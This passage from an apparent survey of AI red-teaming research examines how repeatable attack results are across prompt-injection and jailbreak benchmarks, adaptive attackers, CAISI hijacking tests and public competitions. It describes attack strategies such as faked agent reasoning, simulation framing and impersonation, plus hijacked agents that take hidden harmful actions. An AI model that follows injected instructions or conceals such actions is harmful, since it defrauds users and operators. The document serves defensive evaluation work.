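| Tampering with memory and audit records | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Relying on poisoned knowledge or components | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The first two runs have the same total but differ in five of the six areas. Successes rose by six across two areas and fell by six across three others, so at least 12 of the 60 cases had different outcomes. A developer who looked only at the output row would have thought that attacks now succeeded three times as often.

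Chance alone would produce much of this variation. If every case had a 44% chance of success, independently of the others, the measured rate for 60 cases would typically be about 6 percentage points from the true one. The typical error would be 16 points for ten cases and 35 for two, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out less in smaller samples. The three totals had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which is compatible with the predicted 6, though three runs are too few to measure the spread well. A comparison elsewhere in the paper, apparently using the same agent and the same 60 cases, reports 23 successes, which is outside the range of the three runs.

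Chance explains only part of these results. Jin and colleagues divided the 60 cases into 30 categories of two, and in 16 categories the number of successes was the same in all three runs. If every attack had the same 44% chance of success, only about five categories would match like that. Some attacks must therefore work almost every time and others almost never. But in three categories, neither attack worked in one run and both worked in another. Jin and colleagues advise against using such small categories to rank kinds of risk.

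The same caution applies to ranking agents. In a single run of all 155 cases, attacks on Codex succeeded 44.5% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. Chance could easily produce that four-case gap, but it is very unlikely to explain the much lower rate of 15.5% for Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

Changing the judge also affected individual cases more than the total. For GPT-5.4, the checking programs counted 69 successes in the 155 cases, and a language model without access to their verdicts counted 66. The verdicts differed in 11 cases, but most of the differences cancelled out in the totals.

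*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of social engineering, involves more variation because its attacker improvises. GPT-5.4 plays a fraudster who contacts an AI agent while posing as, for example, a relative or colleague. The fraudster tries to get money or passwords and adjusts its story to the agent's replies, so both sides can take a conversation in a new direction.

The study has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. They cover eight areas of life at four levels of difficulty, with five tasks per combination in each language. The main results cover 13 versions of the agent, with and without added prompt injection, in just over 8,000 conversations, which works out to one conversation per task in each condition.

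On the 160 Chinese tasks without prompt injection, the fraudster succeeded against GPT-6 16.9% of the time and against GPT-5.4 18.1% of the time. That is a difference of two tasks, which is too small to show which model is safer. The smaller model Qwen3-8B lost money or information in 84.3% of the tasks, over 100 more tasks than either GPT model, and it would almost certainly do far worse than them again if the test were rerun.

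### When one discovery leads to another

Totals can vary much more when an automated attacker searches for its own attacks. Bhatt and colleagues adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that archives promising situations and returns to them to try something new. Their attacker looked for prompt injections against an agent that could read files, send email and run commands. They tried two versions, which differed in how they decided whether two situations were the same, and ran each with five seeds for 90 seconds.

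Each run produced between 0 and 16 findings. The first version averaged 1.8 findings per run (standard deviation 1.3), and the second averaged 4.6 (standard deviation 6.0). The second version's average was higher because one seed produced 16 of its 23 findings. The other four seeds averaged 1.75, slightly below the first version.

Bhatt and colleagues found that the averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but they warn that they tried the seeds in only one order. The order matters because the seed with 16 findings came first. If it had come last, the average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and then jumped to 4.6.

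Several of their other experiments used only that unusual seed. In one, they gave the attacker bonus points for promising behaviour, and its findings fell from 16 to 1, which they report as a 94% collapse. But the other four seeds had averaged fewer than two findings without bonus points, so the fall may be due as much to the unusually high starting figure as to the bonuses. The paper's own warning against relying on a single seed applies to this result.

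Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of the findings in their experiments were false alarms, and they confirmed only 13 attacks in the whole study. The range of 0 to 16 therefore shows how much the number of findings varied, false alarms included, and the number of real attacks may have varied more or less.

Even so, there is good reason to expect results from a search to vary more than results from a fixed list. In SkillSafetyBench, the researchers chose the attacks beforehand and each case started afresh, so success in one did not help with the next. Go-Explore builds on what it has already found, so one early discovery can lead to many others. Kaur would count a whole Go-Explore run as one trial, however many findings it produced. The expectation that totals will be steady therefore applies only across many separate trials.

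Automating a red team does not by itself make its results repeatable, as the fully automated Go-Explore experiments show. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts found 12 on the same query budget. The paper also describes its method as more reproducible than manual testing. Automation does make it easier to rerun a campaign and measure how much the results vary.

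### What 400 runs revealed

The 400-run study isolates the attacker's variation better than the others, because its target was an ordinary computer rather than an AI model. Each of four models made 100 attempts, with the same instructions and up to 25 rounds of commands per attempt:

| Attacking model | No services | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
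| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |

A single run would reveal little about most of these models. Earlier work on AI attackers typically used one to ten runs per model, according to a survey the study cites. GPT-4o-mini's rate of full success is 56%, so ten runs would usually produce between three and eight full successes. The study recommends at least 30 runs, which still leaves a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. With 100 runs, the margin is about 10 points. The recommended minimum is much higher than the three or four seeds that Bhatt and colleagues suggest, partly because a yes-or-no result carries little information.

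Claude's results show that even 100 runs can mislead. Its success rate against the web service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50, although the model, instructions and target had not changed. An early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused to attack in 42% of runs. The researcher then audited the logs and found that every one of these "refusals" was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

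Ninety-one of Claude's 1,135 requests failed in this way, and the testing program did not retry them. All 39 of the runs in which Claude fell short of full success contained at least one such error. The 61% therefore reflects the state of Anthropic's servers that night at least as much as Claude's ability. More runs during the same outage would have made the figure more precise, but it still would not have isolated Claude's ability. Random differences between runs tend to cancel out in a total, but an overloaded server or a changed filter can push many runs in the same direction.

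The study also mistakenly ran Claude at a temperature of 1.0 and the other models at 0.3, because the testing program left the setting out of its requests to Anthropic. Two of the models also attacked a different copy of the target machine from the other two. The study is therefore better evidence of how much a single model's results vary between runs than of which model is the most consistent.

### An audit of published attacks

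Outsiders trying to repeat a published test may not have the same model or attacks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) audited six recent papers on attacks against agents that operate a browser or computer. Saban checked whether the model behind each paper's main result was still available in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released the attack text or the program that wrote it.

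Saban concludes that four of the six papers combine a retired target with unreleased attack text, so their figures cannot be reproduced exactly. But the audit's table lists only two of the results as not reproducible and three as partly reproducible. The sixth can be reproduced only by running the attacking model that its researchers released. Some of the papers tested several models, and not all of those models have been retired. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target in two of the papers, but Anthropic withdrew it before the work was finished.

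Saban handwrote new attacks based on the descriptions in the papers and tried them on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 40 attempts worked. Across all multi-step tasks, including other handwritten attacks, all 140 attempts on the newer models failed, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 2.6%. This count excludes a banking task with two apparent successes, because the correct account balance had changed during the experiment. The test could detect successful attacks, since 6% to 7% of attempts worked on older models in simpler tasks.

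Both the attack text and the target had changed, so these results do not show that the original findings were wrong. Saban thinks the text matters most. Some of the original attacks came from programs that had learned through many attempts which wording worked, and a description of the technique does not reproduce that wording. But newer models may also be much harder to attack. According to the audit, prompt injections in Anthropic's own browser tests succeeded 49.36% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to try the original text on the new models or the handwritten text on the old ones.

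Saban wants researchers to publish their attack text or the model that generates it. That would help other testers, but it would also give working attacks to anyone who wanted them. Noumi and colleagues publish none of their attacks. For attacks that still work, sharing the text privately with other testers might be a reasonable compromise.

### What a repeatable protocol has to record

The failures in these studies suggest what testers need to write down:

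- the exact version and settings of every model, including the attacker and the judge, with the dates of the test and the provider's usage policy at the time
- the attack text, or the attacking program with its instructions, seeds, time limit and number of attempts
- the state of the target at the start of each run, and how the testers reset it
- every answer and action, so that another judge can check the same material
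- the result of each run and each case as well as the average, with server errors, blocked requests and unfinished runs counted separately from failed attacks

Resetting the target is easy to get wrong. In the 400-run study, a scanning tool stored results from earlier runs, so only two of the 400 runs started without them. By the study's estimate, the stored results saved each later run only 5 to 30 seconds in one step, but in another test they might reveal the answer.

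Counting blocked requests separately can matter just as much. In SkillSafetyBench, a provider's filter stopped at least one GPT-5.5 run before the agent finished its task, and the benchmark recorded the attack as unsuccessful. The filter may protect users in the same way, but the result is no evidence of how the agent would have behaved without it.

Even a complete record does not guarantee that another team would get the same result. In all of the repeated-run studies here, the researchers reran their own tests, and no study had independent teams follow the same written protocol on the same system. The shop could try this on a small scale by giving two teams the same protocol and separate copies of its agent, and asking them not to discuss their work until both have finished.

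## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

The simplest way to make two teams' results agree is to give both teams the same list of attacks. A fixed list also makes it easier to compare defences. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, tests every defence against the same attacks because a comparison means little if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. But a list loses its value once developers train their systems to resist the attacks on it. Adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to a particular system, are more like real criminals, but their tests vary from one run to the next.

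He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured how well training against known attacks carries over to others. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on known prompt injections and on new ones from an automated attacker. On kinds of attack left out of the training, the attacks' average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but on one of those kinds it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. A test that reused only the training attacks would have missed both the increase and the adaptive attacker's remaining 40.0% success rate.

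### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed lists of attacks or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence.

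The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much work it would take. They defined three levels of access, in which the attacker sees everything inside the model, the probabilities behind its answers, or only the answers. One of their automated attackers was a language model that they trained on its own successes and failures. They gave it the technical description of each defence and 32 sessions of five tries at each target. Another was a search program that kept improving its most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

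| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PI-Guard | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PI-Guard |
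| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

A fixed attack had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving its goal.

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The rates also depend on the model behind the defence. Most of the figures for filters come from agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search program did less well against GPT-5 Mini.

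The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly that a fixed list of attacks can hide a model's weaknesses. The researchers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces that comes with its own attacks. Its standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so every defence got a perfect score. The search program succeeded in 75% of cases both with no defence and with PromptGuard, but in only 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences which only change the prompt add no robustness. That conclusion fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Spotlighting lowered the search program's success rate from 100% to 99%, but not the 28-point drop for GPT-5 Mini.

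### One program against a crowd

The search program and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each.

This comparison favours the people because hundreds of them could attack the same scenario independently, while the program had only one run at each, which Kaur would count as one trial. Nasr and colleagues report that the program's results varied a lot between runs, and they expect several runs to do much better. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller if the program always fails in some scenarios.

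Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The 100% is therefore a good reason to use many different attackers, but it does not show that a typical person beats a program.

The competition also shows why adaptive attacks are hard to turn into measurements. Against an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded when the agent had no defence and 43.7% succeeded when it had Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the agent weaker, but the difference could also come from the prize rules. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. The success rate therefore depends partly on how long those people kept submitting.

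### The US government's hijacking tests

Fixed attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested indirect prompt injection, which it calls "hijacking", on agents running Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that this version resisted known attacks much better than the previous one, and that the strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time.

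CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against this model. They built the attacks using a random selection of the tasks in one of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time in that test.

Holding tasks back matters because an attack tuned to one task may exploit a quirk of that task. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other workplaces, so a real attacker might be able to practise on a system that only resembles the target. CAISI does not report how many attempts or hours the new attacks took to develop, so readers cannot fairly compare the 81% with a rate for another model.

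In a separate experiment, CAISI measured the effect of repetition by trying each attack 25 times. The attacks covered five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Nobody revised the attacks between attempts, so this increase came from the agent's randomness, whereas the increase from 11% to 81% came from better attacks.

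Attacks still failed in a fifth of the cases after 25 attempts, which again suggests that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. CAISI also recommends reporting each malicious task separately, since an average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a file.

### How much adaptation adds

Later comparisons agree that adaptive attacks usually do better, but not on how much better. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, found that its adaptive attack beat fixed ones against nearly every defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with a language model that rewrote its attacks over six rounds. It learned only how often each version had worked. Three of the teams tested the PI-Guard filter, with very different results:

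| Study | Model running the agent | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |

All three teams used AgentDojo, but they differed in the models they tested, the attackers' effort and the tasks they included. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking tasks because they considered them less realistic. Ma and colleagues left out the office tasks because their agents often failed at them without an attack. With GPT-4o-mini and PI-Guard, Ma and colleagues' attacks worked in 56.3% of the banking cases and 8.6% of the travel cases, so the choice of tasks alone could produce a large part of the spread in results.

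The choice of cases also affects He, Wang and colleagues' main comparison. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, on only 40. They chose those 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, so some of the gap comes from the cases and not from adaptation.

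### Defences that held

A few defences stopped most or all adaptive attacks. CaMeL plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone and checks where the information behind each action came from. With GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' fixed and adaptive attacks never got past it. However, the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without it. ROPE, a defence that some of the same researchers developed, allowed 4.4% of adaptive attacks and let the agent complete 59.6% of its tasks. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences like CaMeL, because the design of such defences would have blocked most of the attacks they used.

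He, Wang and colleagues trained their own defence, RETA, on a deliberately varied set of attacks. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 7.5% of the time. With 40 cases, 7.5% is three successes, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The six attacks were also general methods, and no person tried to find a weakness specific to RETA.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a perfect record for a much simpler defence. They gave a chatbot instructions containing three secrets, such as a database access code. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round to extract them, learning from the chatbot's replies. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. In longer tests, five of the six defences tested singly suffered a leak they rated critical, the first in round 39 and the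 last in round 277.

The sixth defence was an output filter, ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the chatbot's instructions. The researchers ran it three times on its own and three times with all the other defences. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and they recorded no leaks. They put the total at 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would be 30,000.

This result is less impressive because the judge, like the filter, looked for exact text from the instructions. A secret that the chatbot reworded or encoded could pass the filter and still count as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in both the filter and the scoring. Their result shows that the filter stops exact copies, but not that an attacker could learn nothing. Even with a perfect judge, three campaigns without a leak using the filter alone would rule out only success rates above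 about 63% per campaign, if each campaign counts as one trial.

The paper also concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which is too strong. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the severity scores were too low for any leak to have included a secret. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. The output filter would not solve the furniture shop's main problem, because an undeserved refund does not contain a secret string for a program to find.

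### Standardising the attacker instead of the attacks

Ma and colleagues object that Nasr and colleagues' attacks often involved people, which makes the test hard to reproduce or run on a large scale. Their alternative, AutoDojo, uses the same attack procedure against every defence but lets the prompts vary. It specifies the attacking model, its instructions, the attacks it starts from, the feedback it receives after each attempt, and the number of rounds.

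In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) let each jailbreak attack send the target model a fixed number of prompts, stopping when one succeeds or the budget runs out. They count calls to the target because every attack needs them and outsiders can observe them. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) similarly measures how long an attacker takes to succeed within a fixed budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort in computation instead, to distinguish attacks that need little of it from those that need a lot. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes predicting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%.

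If testers fix the procedure, they can estimate the probability that a particular attacker, with a particular budget, breaks a particular system. Another team running the same attacker should get a similar rate, apart from chance. Ma and colleagues' own checks are fairly encouraging. With GPT-4o-mini and PI-Guard, three different attacking models had success rates from 24.9% to 28.0%. Doubling the budget from six rounds to 12 raised the rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. But they ran each test only once because of the cost, so they do not know how much these figures would change on a rerun.

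Some features of an adaptive attack seem to repeat even when the prompts do not. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs of an automated attacker that learned as it went. In each run, the attacks had become 37% to 39% less varied by round 12, while the success rate had risen. Part of the decline in variety reflects changes in the length of the attacks. A developer who watched only the success rate would think the test was getting better and miss that it was also covering a narrower range of attacks.

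### What still depends on skill

A standard attacker's strength varies from system to system. He, Wen and colleagues tested 11 jailbreak methods with the same limit of 100 calls. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 98% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B but on none against one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. ReNeLLM succeeded on 97% of requests against that same gpt-oss model. A tester who had chosen Rainbow Teaming as the standard would have got a reproducible result and wrongly concluded from it that the gpt-oss model was safe.

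The budget can also decide which attack looks stronger. With five calls against Llama 3.1 8B, a method that uses a language model to refine its prompts had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for one that makes random changes. With 100 calls, the random method did better, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%. *Fair ASR* therefore recommends reporting the success rate at every budget up to the limit.

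*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reruns published attacks within one framework but keeps each attack's original settings, because a single budget might change how an attack is meant to work. Ma and colleagues used a single budget to compare AutoDojo with four rival attacks, and it was less than the rivals normally use. When they let two of the rivals train for as long as their inventors had intended, both improved against nearly every defence, although AutoDojo still did best against eight defences.

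Testers also have to notice when the attacker isn't working. *RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and describes an attempt to test it with a published adaptive attack, using the original code and instructions. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The researchers left the runs out of their results rather than report a success rate of zero, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Trying the attacker on a positive control first would show whether it works.

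When the attacker changes along with the target, it is hard to tell whether a result reflects the target's resistance or the attacker's skill. Deep and colleagues had three models attack copies of themselves, with no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude's stronger resistance, but Claude may also have been a weaker attacker.

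Even a well-designed standard attacker will become less effective over time. People choose its starting attacks and strategies, and developers can train their systems against its typical output, just as they do with a fixed list of attacks. Unlike a fixed list, AutoDojo can adapt by running again against the retrained system. But if that system has learned to resist every attack AutoDojo's strategies can produce, someone will have to think of new strategies.

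### Whether to assume an unlimited attacker

Nasr and colleagues justify their powerful attacker by citing a long tradition in computer security of assuming that the enemy knows how a defence works. They also argue that a defence offers no real security if an attacker can break it with a day's use of rented computers. He, Wen and colleagues reply that real attackers cannot send unlimited prompts, because companies restrict how fast users can send them and suspend accounts that look abusive.

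The fair assumption about the attacker depends on the claim being tested. If a developer says that nobody can get working instructions for a weapon from its model, one success by a well-funded expert refutes the claim, and the expert can share the method with everyone else. The furniture shop's claim was about a stranger with no inside knowledge who sends up to 200 emails. An attacker who has studied the agent's internals for a month could break that agent without refuting the claim.

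The shop should still be careful about how it limits the attacker. A limit of 200 emails to the shop does not stop someone from practising on a similar agent first, and CAISI's attacks worked in workplaces they weren't designed for. Secrecy may not help much either. MELON relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about, yet the search program succeeded against it 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how MELON worked. With that information, it succeeded 95% of the time.

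Testing with an unlimited attacker is also a poor way to choose which defence to buy. If the attacker breaks nearly every defence, its success against one product is little help in judging whether another is better, for the same reason that testers learned so little from Kaur's procedure with rates of 0.9 and 0.85. Tests with a limited attacker can show differences in the effort an attack takes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search program needed a median of 13 queries for its first success against an undefended agent. When PI-Guard defended the agent, the program failed in 29% of cases and needed a median of 46 queries in the rest. A shop that blocks suspicious senders after 20 emails might find that delay useful, but in the same tests PI-Guard cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

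## Evidence from public red-teaming competitions

Public competitions invite hundreds of people to attack the same AI systems and pay those who succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends using them to find new attacks for testing models that resist known ones. Because so many people attack the same systems, the results also show how much a red team's findings depend on who the attackers are.

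An early large competition took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, where each visitor had under an hour to make chatbots misbehave. Newer competitions run online for weeks, and the targets are often agents that can send email, spend money or change files. Gray Swan, which also sells automated red teaming, hosted the two large competitions described here.

### How a competition works as a test

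The organisers write a set of scenarios, each with an agent, an ordinary task, a harmful action and rules for deciding whether an attack succeeded. In a scenario based on the furniture shop, competitors might write a customer's email and succeed if the agent paid an undeserved refund. Everyone gets the same scenarios and choice of models. The website hides the models' names, so competitors cannot easily single out a company they dislike. Automatic judges give quick verdicts, so competitors can revise an attack and try again.

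*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents running one of 22 models, in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent had information that its user was 14, and competitors tried to make it buy a gun. Anyone who disagreed with the automatic judge could appeal to experts at the British and American governments' AI institutes. The competitors succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model in every scenario.

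Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%, and Gray Swan reports rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for individual models. But the paper's breakdown by type of attack gives an average of 12.7%, so it must count or average differently. In that breakdown, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect prompt injections 27.1%.

The prizes, worth $171,800 in total, rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. A competitor with one good attack therefore had a reason to reuse it wherever it might work.

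### 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. The main results exclude four of these scenarios, which were a pilot.

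In most scenarios, a winning attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. For example, competitors tried to make an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so the user would miss the deadline. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. The organisers based the pass mark on earlier competitions and did not tune it to this one.

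The competitors succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Competitors succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13.

These rates depend on which attacks are counted. Competitors could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack to the judges, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate is 12.8% of submitted attacks, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The lower figure is closer to an attacker's chance of success on each try, although it counts successful attacks that competitors did not submit as failures.

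The rates would also be higher if attackers did not have to hide the attack. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed that check, so its 0.5% rate implies that roughly 2% of attempts produced the harmful action. The 16% and 2% rates are more relevant to the furniture shop, because it loses its money whether or not the agent mentions the refund.

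### Successes kept pace with attempts

Dziemian and colleagues found that, for every model, the total number of successful attacks rose in nearly a straight line as competitors made more attempts. Even against Opus 4.5, competitors kept succeeding about five times per thousand attempts. If they had been using up a model's weaknesses, the success rate would have fallen and the total would have levelled off. A longer competition would almost certainly have produced more successful attacks.

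However, the straight line is weak evidence that competitors kept finding new *kinds* of failure. The organisers removed only exact copies, so a winning attack with one word changed counted as a new success. Against several models, the number of successes rose faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because competitors had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. The second main wave also added new scenarios, which could have kept the total rising even if competitors had exhausted the first set. The organisers could test whether competitors were still finding new kinds of failure by grouping similar attacks and counting the groups that contain only one attack, as in the estimates of unseen failures described earlier.

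### Patterns across models and scenarios

The competition offers good evidence that red teaming finds patterns in attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attacks, then reduced the labels to 27 strategies, such as claiming urgency, impersonating someone in authority or faking the agent's own reasoning. The same strategies appeared throughout the competition. About half of all attempts included a claim that the harmful action had a legitimate purpose.

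Knowing an attack's strategy doesn't help much in predicting whether the attack will work. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, with faked reasoning the highest. The other three did clearly worse, and emotional appeals came last at 1.6%. The average attempt combined four strategies, which probably hides some of the differences between strategies. The most successful strategies varied between tool-using, coding and computer-operating agents.

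The near-identical attacks are more useful to a developer. One group of 63 attacks, all presenting the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes in wording. An attack from the 2025 challenge had similarly worked in 58% of scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B.

Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of this kind, containing 117 attacks in total. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, one person wrote all the attacks. If the person who wrote the simulation attacks had not entered, the competition might have missed its most widely effective attack, even though the weakness would still have been there.

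### Which attacks transfer to other models

To find out whether an attack on one model also works on others, the researchers took up to nine winning attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They then tried these attacks on every model that could handle them. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success against Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
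|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% against weaker models |

The 2025 challenge showed the same asymmetry. Andy Zou of Gray Swan says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of its attacks transferred between models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a well-defended model exploits a weakness that most models share, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models.

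Scenario difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Competitors beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 scenarios, and those were probably the easier ones, where even ordinary attacks would do well against other models. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate the effect of scenario difficulty from that of attack strength. Competitors could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the contest, which may have made transfer look more common than it is.

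Attacks found against weak models are a poor test of a strong one. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks were found against Opus 4.5, and the whole collection succeeded against it 2.5% of the time. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 with only the attacks found against Qwen would have seen none succeed.

The ranking of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition, and the Claude models were still the most resistant when the researchers tried the 2,679 stored attacks. Claude models had also done best in the 2025 challenge, which used different scenarios and earlier models. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition, but the stored attacks worked less often against it (45%) than against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Much of its high rate in the competition came from the scenarios in which the agent operated a computer, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded.

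The models' general ability did not predict their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

### Winning attacks that failed the second time

The researchers also retried the successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models and on several of the weaker ones. The organisers had run each attack only once per model because there were so many attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results less reliable.

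Chance alone can produce this result. Suppose the furniture shop's testers send 100 different emails, of which 10 always get a refund and 90 get one a tenth of the time. On average, the first run produces 10 + 9 = 19 successes. If the testers resend only those 19, the 10 that always work succeed again, but only about one of the other nine does, for a total of about 11. If they resend all 100, they should again get about 19 successes, though the nine or so that succeed by chance will mostly be different emails.

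This matters for regression tests. If a shop saved the 19 winning emails and tried each one again without changing the agent, successes would fall from 19 to 11, and the shop could easily conclude that the agent had improved by more than 40%. To avoid this mistake, testers need to run the saved attacks several times on both the old and the new version.

### A few people did most of the attacking

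The competitors chose to enter, so they may not resemble criminals or a company's own testers. The 50 most active people, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successes. One competitor, who later became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan, had 924 successes in the 2025 challenge.

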